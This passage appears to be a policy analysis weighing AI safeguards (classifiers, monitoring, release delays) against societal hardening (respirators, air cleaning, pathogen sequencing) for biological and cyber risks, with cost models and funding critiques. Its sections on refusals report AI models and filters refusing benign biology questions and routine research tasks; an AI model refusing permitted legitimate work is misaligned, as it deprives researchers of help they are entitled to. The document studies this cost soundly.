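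Engineers can reduce this danger by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to forge both. If each method had a 10% chance of failing within a decade and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. But a model with much better general mathematical ability could find weaknesses in both, so the true chance is probably higher.

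## What each strategy costs and what it buys

Using blocking and hardening together leaves less harm than using either alone, but their costs differ greatly. Filtering a company's traffic takes about 1% more computing power, while reusable masks for America's essential workers would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Which is the better investment depends mostly on effects these figures don't include, such as filters interrupting research and masks also helping in natural pandemics.

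### Filters, trials and delays

Classifiers have become much cheaper to run. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%. The next version adds about 1%, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05% of harmless questions. It checks every exchange with a probe that needs little extra computing because it reuses calculations the model has already made, and it sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing, the added cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.

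Other monitoring can cost far more, such as the roughly 20% of extra computing that OpenAI needed to watch Astra.

Trials with people are slow, but they needn't be expensive by the standards of AI companies. The eight-week laboratory trial took 1,224 participant-weeks. If each cost $2,000 in pay, staff and supplies (an invented figure), the total would be about $2.4 million. Detecting a doubling of novices' success would take a trial of 640 people, at about $10 million. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months, and says the main barrier is finding talented people, especially for operations, rather than money. Trials this long don't fit companies' release schedules, so somebody has to run them separately.

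Delay may be the largest cost to the developer. If a new model would bring in an extra $200 million a month, holding it back for two weeks costs about as much as ten years of the cheaper classifiers in the example above. Society loses less than the developer does if customers can use another model in the meantime, but loses more if the new model would have sped up medical research.

### Legitimate research that models refuse

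A filter with a low overall refusal rate can still refuse a large share of biologists' questions. Suppose one question in a thousand involves advanced biology, and the filter wrongly refuses 40% of those. Those refusals add only 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports this problem in chemistry, where the first classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions in a basic test but 26% in a much harder one.

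*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology questions that they should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 benign ones that they should answer. Most models answered over 98% of the benign questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky questions, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the benign ones. Its mistakes were mostly refusals of harmless questions about risky subjects, so they would mainly affect people who work on those subjects, such as virologists.

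The results are worse for agents doing research tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, which refused between 7% and 74% of 61 routine tasks adapted from published work. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a hidden biological hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* suggests that the filters were reacting to words like "pathogen" instead of the underlying biology. GPT-5.5's external filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%.

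A model can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing many more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on BioTIER's risky questions rose by 28 percentage points, while its rate of answering benign ones changed by no more than about two points. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models would assess biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of toxins and 38% of harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. Sonnet's extra caution blocked many more harmless sequences, but given the margins of error, it may not be better at refusing toxins. LatchBio later found that a version of Grok 4.6 had the best combined score for refusing disguised hazards and completing routine research, mainly because of the model's own judgment.

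None of these tests measures the cost in dollars. Suppose 100,000 biologists each lose two hours a month to refusals, and their time is worth $60 an hour. The lost time would be worth $144 million a year, far more than the classifiers in the example cost to run. The total would be higher if a refusal delayed an important treatment, and lower if researchers could easily switch models or get an exemption. *RefusalBench* (2026) treats how much safeguards impede legitimate research as an open question.

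### Masks, air cleaners and sequencing

RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful prices for hardening. It estimates what the United States would need to keep essential services running through an extreme pandemic, assuming those services depend on 16 million workers.

| Defense | Amount | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | One for each of 16 million workers | $400 million to $800 million |
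| Portable air cleaners | 10 million, for 1.6 billion square meters | $500 million to $1 billion |
| Sequencing nasal swabs | 10,000 swabs a day | $129 million a year |
| Sequencing airplane wastewater | Daily samples from ten airports | $131 million a year |

The lower equipment prices are based on the government buying over several years. Buying everything within one year would double the price, because manufacturers would have to expand quickly. The respirator estimate does not include storage and replacement, and filters last only two to five years on the shelf.

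The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* counts about 50 million essential workers. Buying each of them a reusable respirator at $20 to $40 would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. Disposable masks would cost far more. *Numbers unmasked* (2008) reported an estimate by the US workplace safety regulator that protecting one health worker through a flu pandemic would take either 480 disposable masks, at $240 in total, or one reusable respirator with spare filters, at $40. The national stockpile had about 540 million disposable N95s in 2022, which would give 50 million workers one a day for less than 11 days.

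The air cleaners, which are makeshift units for emergencies, cost $0.31 to $0.63 per square meter. An office of 1,000 square meters with three-meter ceilings would need seven, for $350 to $700 in total. If each used 100 watts for 2,000 hours a year, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, running all 10 million would cost $300 million a year, excluding replacement filters. Keeping them in storage would therefore be much cheaper, but stored units do nothing about ordinary flu.

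Patel and colleagues also assume near-perfect behavior. Their plan reduces exposure enough only if workers and infected people both wear well-fitting masks whenever they are indoors together. Their prices cover only the equipment, so getting people to use it properly would cost extra.

The sequencing cost estimates are for a system that detects a new pathogen before 1% of people have caught it. Detecting it at 0.1%, close to Snyder-Beattie's goal, would take ten times as much sequencing and cost about $2.5 billion a year. The estimates are rough even for the 1% target, because the report's summary recommends different amounts of sequencing than its cost calculation uses. At the same unit prices, the summary's amounts would cost about $208 million a year for wastewater and $8 million for swabs.

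Software costs vary even more. Google's programmers worked no more slowly in Rust than in C++, so writing new code in a memory-safe language may cost little extra once programmers know it. Replacing old code would cost $20 a line, or $600 million for 30 million lines, if a programmer costs $200,000 a year and can rewrite 10,000 lines in that time. At the same salary, the seL4 proof would have cost about $460 a line. AI should reduce both figures, though people would still have to check that the new program does what the old one did.

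### Two ways to spend on the same pandemic

The published estimates mostly compare a program's price with the cost of a pandemic. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2021) said that even its most ambitious program, at about $10 billion a year, would cost a small fraction of what COVID-19 had. This is a good argument that the United States could afford the program, but the program's value also depends on how likely another pandemic is and how much of the damage the program would prevent.

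Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineered pandemic has a 0.2% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $20 billion a year. A hardening program that costs $2 billion a year and cuts losses by 10% saves $2 billion a year, so it only breaks even. If natural pandemics have a 2% yearly chance and cost the same, and the program cuts those losses by 10% too, it saves another $20 billion a year. In total, it saves $11 for every $1 spent.

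Suppose AI companies spend $100 million a year on safeguards that cut the engineered risk by 20%. This saves $4 billion, a return of 40 to 1. But if attackers can use an equally capable open-weight model after three months, and the safeguards do nothing for the rest of the year, the return falls to 10 to 1.

| Yearly chance of a natural pandemic | Months a year that safeguards work | Return on hardening | Return on blocking |
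|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 12 | 1 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| 2% | 12 | 11 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| 2% | 3 | 11 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.6% | 3 | 4 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.2% | 3 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The ranking therefore depends on how much hardening helps against natural disease and how long blocking lasts. With a 2% chance of a natural pandemic, hardening has the better return if safeguards work for less than about 3.3 months a year. Open-weight models currently trail by roughly three to seven months, depending on the test, which is close to the point where the ranking changes.

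The 2% figure may be too high. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 4% to 11% or higher chance of a pandemic in the next 20 years, based on the historical record. That is about 0.2% to 0.6% a year, the range in the last two rows. The Federation also cites experts who think severe natural epidemics might become three times as likely within a few decades, which would raise the upper figure to nearly 2%.

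The three-month assumption may understate the value of blocking. If developers keep releasing better models, each with safeguards, attackers who use open-weight models will always be some months behind the newest help. But this delay matters only if the newest help makes a pandemic more likely than last year's did. For much of what BioTIER tests, attackers don't need to wait. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, gave substantive answers to 95% of the risky questions, though the test didn't measure whether those answers were correct.

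Adding the $144 million in lost research time would reduce blocking's return from 40:1 to about 16:1, or to 4:1 if the safeguards last only three months. A release delay would reduce it further.

Hardening prevents more total harm than blocking, despite its lower return. It saves $22 billion a year at 11 to 1, while blocking saves $4 billion at 40 to 1. Someone with only $100 million to spend should care most about the return, but a government that can afford both programs should also consider the total.

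RAND's prices suggest that a basic hardening program could cost much less than $2 billion a year. Spread over five years, the respirators and air cleaners would cost $180 million to $360 million a year, and sequencing would bring the total to between $440 million and $620 million. The program would break even if it cut the expected loss from engineered pandemics by 2% to 3%. If Americans would bear only a quarter of the $10 trillion loss, the program would have to cut their share by 9% to 12%. That seems plausible if the respirators keep power and water running, but nobody has measured the reduction. The 20% reduction from safeguards is also a guess, because the laboratory trial was too small to show how much AI help there was for them to block.

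### Are the probabilities worth using?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that estimates of AI risk are forecasters' personal judgments, unlike probabilities based on past events, as in car insurance, or on a precise model, as in poker. They consider the other inputs just as uncertain, because nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost when a policy restricts AI. Restrictions might also make catastrophes more likely, in which case the 20% reduction in the example should be an increase. They also see no clear way to quantify the harm of violating people's freedom.

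One reply is that every budget implies a probability, even if nobody writes it down. A program is worth its price only if the yearly chance of the disaster is at least

yearly cost ÷ (share of the loss prevented × size of the loss)

The break-even chance is 0.2% for the $2 billion hardening program, counting only engineered pandemics, and 0.005%, or one in 20,000, for the $100 million of safeguards. A government that rejects the hardening program because it isn't worth the money is acting as if the chance is below 0.2%, even if it refuses to estimate that chance.

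The reply has limits, because a government may reject a program for other reasons, such as distrust of the agency that would run it or a belief that a restriction is unfair. The formula also needs guesses about how well the program works. But it shows whether a disagreement about probability affects the decision. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance at 0.01% and another at 1%, both should still support the safeguards if they accept the other inputs.

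Natural pandemics have a historical record, though a short one. At a 0.2% yearly chance, their expected damage would justify the $2 billion hardening program even if the chance of an engineered pandemic were zero. Hardening therefore fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that still help if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. A government would still need rough numbers to decide how much to spend and whether to buy masks before sequencing.

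Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish risks that more research might show to be zero from those that will stay uncertain. Their example of the first kind is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The risk of an engineered pandemic is partly of this kind, because a larger laboratory trial could show whether AI gives novices much help, though it couldn't show whether anyone will attempt an attack.

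Researchers can also check some of the judgments behind these estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of the eight-week trial. Forecasters who predict such trials well deserve somewhat more trust when they estimate the larger risk, though predicting a trial is much easier than predicting a pandemic.

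Waiting for better evidence also has a cost. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) argues that in biology, missing a real danger costs far more than a false alarm. In its example, a year of unnecessary safeguards wastes $100 million, while a year without necessary ones has an expected cost of $4 billion. This supports cheap precautions while trials continue, but it is a weaker argument for a long release delay or a ban on open-weight models, which could cost far more than $100 million.

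### Who pays

AI companies pay for evaluations, classifiers and delays, then pass some of the cost on to customers. Scientists lose time when a model refuses their legitimate questions. Taxpayers, employers and building owners pay for most hardening.

Companies have too little reason to spend on safeguards because most of the benefit goes to other people. If a court took everything from a company worth $500 billion after a pandemic that did $10 trillion in damage, the company's owners would still bear only 5% of the loss. Safeguards that save society $4 billion a year would therefore save the owners $200 million. If a court could link the attack to the company in only a quarter of cases, the owners would save $50 million, less than the $100 million the safeguards cost. Competition makes this worse when customers can move to a model with fewer restrictions.

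But a company can also refuse too many requests. The public would blame it for helping to start an epidemic, while few people would notice if its refusals delayed a treatment by a year. A company that loses little when it refuses to help with research may therefore prefer a crude filter to a more accurate one that takes longer to build. The same company could spend too little on safeguards and still refuse too many requests.

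Governments underinvest partly because a successful defense is hard to see. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many states have started getting rid of protective equipment as their 2020 purchases expire and the case for paying for storage becomes less visible. Manufacturers also can't count on steady orders. Patel and colleagues think government purchases would have to keep factories ready, because private buyers are unlikely to use all the extra capacity. Even cheap public work is vulnerable, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns of proposed budget cuts at NIST and at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both work on preventing misuse of AI and biotechnology.

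Employers have some reason to pay for respirators themselves. The Federation of American Scientists puts reusable respirators at about $3 per worker a year, and says an infected employee can cost $340 a day. An employer who expects a pandemic every 50 years would spend $150 per worker between pandemics, and would break even if the respirators prevented about half a day of illness per worker. Jackson similarly argues, about AI risks in general, that a firm able to manage disruption can overtake competitors that adopted AI earlier.

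The $3 figure leaves out the expense of the full protection program, often including medical evaluations, that American rules usually require of employers who hand out reusable respirators. That expense may explain why few employers buy them. The Federation of American Scientists wants regulators to say in advance when they would relax these rules in a pandemic. It also wants employers that receive federal preparedness money to keep one reusable respirator for each essential worker. Employers could use that money to buy the respirators, so taxpayers would still pay for some of them.

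## How the two should share funding

In 2026, AI companies, governments and foundations announced billions of dollars for protection against AI risks, but much of that is computing credits, discounts and promises. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. The grant program covers biology, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the money is likely to pay for hardening. In biology, the Foundation plans to prioritize "pathogen-agnostic" work, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning.

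*Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) gives two larger figures. The Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programs, including medical research and jobs, and some of that counts toward an earlier $25 billion commitment. Adding the three figures would therefore count some dollars more than once.

OpenAI itself made a separate $1 billion pledge in September. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the pledge covers subsidized access to the company's cybersecurity models, plus training, technical support and partnerships. The first recipients are American water utilities, grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

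Britain's main commitments, announced in October, include £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab that will work on early detection, vaccines and treatments (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). Stan (*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026) points out that none of the companies' share is cash and that the government gave no time period for its own £100 million.

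Philanthropists also fund research on AI models. According to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which mostly studies how to control AI systems that misbehave on their own. The Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million for the University of Virginia's study of whether benchmark scores predict laboratory skill (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, 2026).

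| Funder and purpose | Amount | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation: AI resilience | Over $130 million | Grants | Being finalized when announced |
| OpenAI: cyberdefense for essential services | $1 billion | Subsidized access, training and support | Pledged |
| UK: AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Public money | Announced |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: the same lab | Up to £200 million | Credits, model access and support | Pledged |
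| UK: disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Public money | Announced |
| UK: AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Public money | Announced |
| UK: cyber shield and vulnerability center | £130 million | Public money | Announced |
| Nvidia: UK AI safety research | $250 million | Computing power | Pledged |
| Coefficient Giving: Redwood Research | $36 million | Grant | Awarded |
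| Hewlett Foundation: University of Virginia | $3.4 million | Grant | Awarded |

These figures can't be meaningfully added together because they cover different periods and a pledge may take years to become a payment. Credits also cost the company less than their face value. If, hypothetically, a company spends 40 pence to supply £1 worth of model use, £100 million in credits costs it £40 million. The laboratory also can't use credits to buy equipment such as a sequencing machine.

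Much relevant spending is also not labeled as AI spending. For example, the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* describes a large investment in national biosecurity centers, which would help whether or not an attacker used a chatbot. The table also omits companies' spending on their own filters and monitoring, which may make up most spending on blocking.

### Comparing the last dollar

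If blocking leaves a share *B* of the harm from some threat, and hardening leaves a share *H* of whatever gets past blocking, together they leave *B* × *H*. Cutting either share by 1% cuts the product by 1%, so a funder should compare the percentage cut the next dollar would buy in each and spend it where the cut is larger. Returns usually shrink as spending grows, so the two cuts eventually become equal, and from then on the funder should divide the money to keep them equal.

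As an illustration, let *x* be the amount spent on blocking and *y* the amount spent on hardening, both in millions of dollars, and suppose that

*B* = 0.4 + 0.6*e*^(−*x*/50)

*H* = 0.3 + 0.7*e*^(−*y*/1000)

With no spending, both shares are 1. As spending grows, blocking approaches a floor of 0.4 quickly and hardening approaches a floor of 0.3 slowly. The percentage cut from the next $1 million is roughly

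blocking: 100 × 0.012*e*^(−*x*/50) ÷ *B*

hardening: 100 × 0.0007*e*^(−*y*/1000) ÷ *H*

The first $1 million cuts the remaining harm by 1.2% if spent on blocking and by 0.07% if spent on hardening. Blocking should therefore get all the money until it has received about $186 million, when another $1 million spent on it would also cut the remaining harm by only 0.07%. After that, nearly all new money should go to hardening. With a total budget of $1 billion, blocking should get about $202 million, only $16 million more than with a budget of $186 million.

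| Blocking | Hardening | Share of harm left |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Nothing | 0.40 |
| Nothing | $1 billion | 0.56 |
| $800 million | $200 million | 0.35 |
| $500 million | $500 million | 0.29 |
| $300 million | $700 million | 0.26 |
| $202 million | $798 million | 0.25 |
| $100 million | $900 million | 0.28 |

In this example, blocking alone works better than hardening alone, but the best split spends four times as much on hardening as on blocking. Asking which strategy is better can therefore mislead a funder who can fund both. The best split also depends on the budget. A funder with $100 million should spend all of it on blocking, but a government with $5 billion should spend about $361 million on blocking and the rest on hardening, which leaves a risk of 0.12.

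Both curves are invented, and nobody has measured real ones. The split doesn't have to be exact, because in this example spending anywhere from $100 million to $300 million on blocking leaves 25% to 28% of the harm.

### If blocking has a higher floor

The floor for blocking is the share of harm that no amount of spending on safeguards can prevent, perhaps because attackers use open-weight models or need no model at all. A higher floor makes each dollar spent on blocking less useful. In the next table, the budget stays at $1 billion and hardening works as before.

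| Floor for blocking | Best amount for blocking | Best amount for hardening | Blocking alone leaves | Best split leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $202 million | $798 million | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | $141 million | $859 million | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | $75 million | $925 million | 0.90 | 0.53 |

At a floor of 0.7, where safeguards can prevent at most 30% of the harm, hardening alone does better than blocking alone, but blocking should still get $141 million. The first dollars spent on blocking are good value because it takes little money to reach its floor. Even at a floor of 0.9, where safeguards can prevent at most 10% of the harm, blocking should get some of the money.

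If a funder expected a floor of 0.4 and kept to the 202–798 split, but the floor was really 0.7, 0.434 of the harm would remain. The best split would leave 0.428, so reallocating the money hardly helps. The higher floor matters mainly because it leaves more harm that only hardening can reduce, which makes it a stronger argument for increasing the hardening budget than for cutting the blocking budget.

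The rule also assumes that hardening works equally well against every attacker who gets past blocking, though these attackers may be more skilled than average.

### Several threats at once

Funders should compare defenses against the same threat by the percentage each cuts from losses, because their effects multiply. Losses from different threats are added together, so a funder choosing between threats should compare the dollars or lives saved.

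Suppose that engineered pandemics cause an expected loss of $20 billion a year, and that spending $1 million on air cleaning cuts this loss by 0.05%, or $10 million. Suppose also that attacks on small utilities cause an expected loss of $2 billion a year, and that spending $1 million on the utilities' security cuts this loss by 0.2%, or $4 million. The security work reduces its loss by a percentage four times as large but saves less than half as much money.

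Funders should count every threat that a threat-agnostic defense reduces. If the same air cleaning also cut $5 billion in yearly flu losses by 0.05%, it would save another $2.5 million. The $1 million of air cleaning would then be worth $12.5 million, but a health ministry that counted only flu would value it at $2.5 million, and a security agency that counted only attacks would value it at $10 million. Each might turn down a project that they should fund together.

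### Money that has to move early, or can't move at all

Under the rule, blocking has priority for the first $186 million, but hardening need not wait until that money is spent. A company can improve a filter in weeks, while a city may need years to install air cleaners, so a funder who can afford both should start on the air cleaners at once. Delay can also raise prices by forcing a rush. RAND estimates that buying respirators and air cleaners within a year would double their price. If a rush doubled all hardening prices, $798 million would buy what $399 million buys now, and the best split above would leave 32% of the harm instead of 25%.

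Evaluations complicate the rule because they help both strategies. Suppose a funder has $100 million and two possible hardening projects. If fully funded, one would prevent 100 deaths and the other 20, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random prevents 60 deaths on average. If an evaluation lets the funder pick the better project three times out of four, the average rises to 80. The funder could then spend up to $25 million of the budget on the evaluation and still do at least as well as choosing at random, assuming deaths prevented are proportional to project funding. A funder who counts evaluations only as part of blocking will miss this benefit and fund too few of them. The benefit disappears if the developer keeps the results to itself.

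The $3.4 million study of benchmark scores looks cheap compared with sums like these, because its results could change how much governments spend on stopping novices.

Much of the money can't be allocated according to the rule. A foundation can't redirect an AI company's safeguard budget to hospital ventilation, for example. If $500 million of the $1 billion in the example were committed to company safeguards, the other $500 million should go to hardening. The result would be 0.29, which is worse than 0.25 but much better than the result of spending the whole billion on safeguards. Subsidized model access is also hard to redirect. A water company can use it to find a flaw in an old controller but not to buy a new one.

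Philanthropists should therefore consider what others already fund instead of dividing their own grants according to the ideal split. Suppose companies spend $300 million on blocking and governments spend $100 million on hardening. On the curves above, another $1 million would cut the remaining harm by about 0.007% if spent on blocking and 0.068% if spent on hardening, so a foundation should give all of it to hardening. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT (2025), used a similar principle for AI Security Institute grants, prioritizing projects that wouldn't happen without the funding.

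Some of the funding gaps are on the blocking side. For example, outsiders have little reason to trust a company's tests of its own model unless somebody independent checks the results. But filling a gap can also just save the developer money. If a foundation gives $10 million for safety tests and the developer then cuts its own testing by $10 million, total spending on testing stays the same.

### Biology, cybersecurity and influence operations

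The three domains call for different splits. In biology, blocking is most likely to work against novices who want to make a known pathogen, so the 0.4 row of the floor table may fit best. AI companies can pay for most of that blocking, while public and philanthropic money goes to respirators, clean air, detection and DNA screening. These defenses need money now because few of them could be finished within a few months of a worrying test result.

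In cybersecurity, the threshold for blocking is probably higher, because attackers can download models that are only months behind the frontier and filters also obstruct defenders. Most of the outside money should help volunteer maintainers repair flaws and help small utilities replace or disconnect old equipment. Giving these groups more AI to find flaws would help less, because they mostly lack people to fix them. OpenAI's pledge will do the most good if much of it turns out to be hands-on support.

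The 0.9 row is a poor fit for influence operations because it would send $925 million to defenses such as prebunking and context notes, whose effects outside experiments are small or uncertain. The threat-specific strategy also looks weak here, because models rarely refuse to write political material. When both strategies look weak, it makes sense to spend less, starting with account investigations and measuring how many people these campaigns reach. Warnings before a conversation are cheap enough to test widely.

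Britain's plans give a real split to compare. The four AI security items in the Treasury's announcement come to £415 million:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | £165 million | 40% |
| Cyberdefense | £130 million | 31% |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 29% |

If the institute's share counts as blocking, the split is 29 to 71. This is fairly close to the example's 20 to 80, but partly by accident. The institute studies AI risks in general and has funded some resilience research, and companies pay for their own safeguards on top of this. Not all the hardening is threat-agnostic, since the £65 million for surveillance and treatments includes medical countermeasures for "priority pathogens". None of the four items is specifically for influence operations. Using newspaper totals would distort the comparison further. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports more than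 £700 million, but that includes support for British technology companies.

### Measuring where help is needed

A funder who wants to make a country more resilient needs to know where it is weak. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this in three parts. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as dense population or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what a society can use right after an attack. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that make attacks less likely or less damaging.

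An assessor chooses a risk, picks measurable indicators for each part of it, and collects data from statistics, officials or experts. The framework so far covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | Number and severity of past attacks | Population health, presence of extremist groups |
| **Coping capacity** | Incident response, share of systems patched | Medical stockpiles, trained responders |
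| **Adaptive capacity** | Supply of future security workers, security standards | DNA order screening, long-term emergency plans |

In a trial on Australia, Gandhi and colleagues found possible weaknesses in medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, government cybersecurity and the supply of security workers. Those are useful leads for a funder, but the researchers didn't attempt overall scores in this first trial. They also found it hard to judge whether Australia was prepared enough, because they had no agreed standard or comparable results from other countries. They got detailed data on biology from an existing health security index but found no equally useful index for cybersecurity.

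The framework can show where a country is weak, but the allocation rule also requires an estimate of how much improvement a dollar would buy. A mask shortage is cheap to fix, while a shortage of trained doctors may take a decade to fix. Suppose a country scores 20 out of 100 on hospital capacity and 60 on patching. If raising patching by ten points costs $50 million and prevents twice as much harm as a $500 million hospital program, patching should come first despite its better score. Assessors could provide much of the missing information by recording the cost and expected effect of improving each indicator.

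National averages can also hide the weakest organizations. A country may patch quickly overall while its small water companies patch almost nothing. Gandhi and colleagues say assessors can apply the framework to cities or sectors instead, which would suit a program such as OpenAI's better than a country score. Some indicators only roughly measure what matters. The number of people using GitHub, a site for sharing code, is weak evidence of whether a rural hospital can hire a security engineer.

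Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that developers could use the results to decide how readily a model should refuse requests in different countries. That seems much less promising than using them to direct funding, because someone in a well-defended country can attack a hospital in a poorly defended one, and a pandemic can spread from one to the other.

### When AI companies pay for the defenses

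AI companies profit from models that create some of the risk, so it is fair for them to pay for defenses. But they gain from deciding how the money is spent. OpenAI announced its $1 billion pledge on the day it released Astra, and much of the pledge is access to its own products. A water utility that trains its staff on those products may become a paying customer when the subsidy ends. A utility with no security team would still be unwise to refuse the help, but it should ask beforehand what happens when the subsidy runs out and whether it could switch to another supplier.

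Credits can also distort the choice of defenses. A laboratory with £200 million in model credits and £100 million in cash has a strong reason to look for problems that models can solve. It might search for drug candidates when testing air filters in care homes would prevent more deaths, because credits can pay for the drug search but not the filter tests. The British lab plans to be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee, which should help if the committee can recommend work that uses no AI.

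*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies use the word "resilience" in promotional material and arguments against regulation. This can shift responsibility to the people who have to live with the technology. The paper adapts the societal capacity framework to assess companies that deploy AI agents, and tries it on Microsoft's public documents. A company adds to society's vulnerability as more people depend on its products, and improves coping capacity by giving customers tools to detect and recover from failures. A similar assessment of an AI developer could compare its donations with the risks its products add. It would need evidence from outside the company, since companies mostly publish what they want people to know.

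Independent testing creates a more serious conflict of interest, because a tester's findings could delay a profitable model. The OpenAI Foundation plans to fund outside evaluation of AI models, but much of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. Zaremba, who leads the resilience program, co-founded OpenAI. An evaluator hoping for another grant might soften a harsh finding about OpenAI even if nobody asked.

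Funding from a separate philanthropist reduces this problem but may not remove it. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate the Hugging Face breach. Stan notes that Redwood's funder, Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. This raises a concern about incentives, but it is not evidence that Redwood softened its findings. Coefficient Giving also has AI and biosecurity investments, and the Against Malaria Foundation announces in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it will receive some of the proceeds. Giving the proceeds away weakens any private profit motive, but the donor and the charity still benefit if the investments rise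 in value.

Funding that depends on share prices could also fall when people need it most. If a foundation holds 80% of its wealth in AI shares and an AI-enabled attack halves their price, the foundation loses 40% of its wealth just as hospitals and evaluators need more money.

Donors could reduce these conflicts by paying cash several years in advance into a fund they don't control, and by letting evaluators publish without donor approval. Donors should also publish how much each recipient gets. The OpenAI Foundation has partly done this for its medical work. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) names several recipients of more than $125 million in data grants, whereas Zaremba's announcement of the resilience grants names none and promises details later.

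A levy on AI companies would be more secure than voluntary funding, because companies couldn't withdraw the money after an unwelcome finding. If their combined yearly revenue were $200 billion (an invented figure), a 0.5% levy would raise $1 billion in cash, which could buy masks or pay software maintainers. A government that came to rely on the levy would have a reason to want AI revenue to grow, but it could still fund an evaluator whose findings might stop a company's launch.
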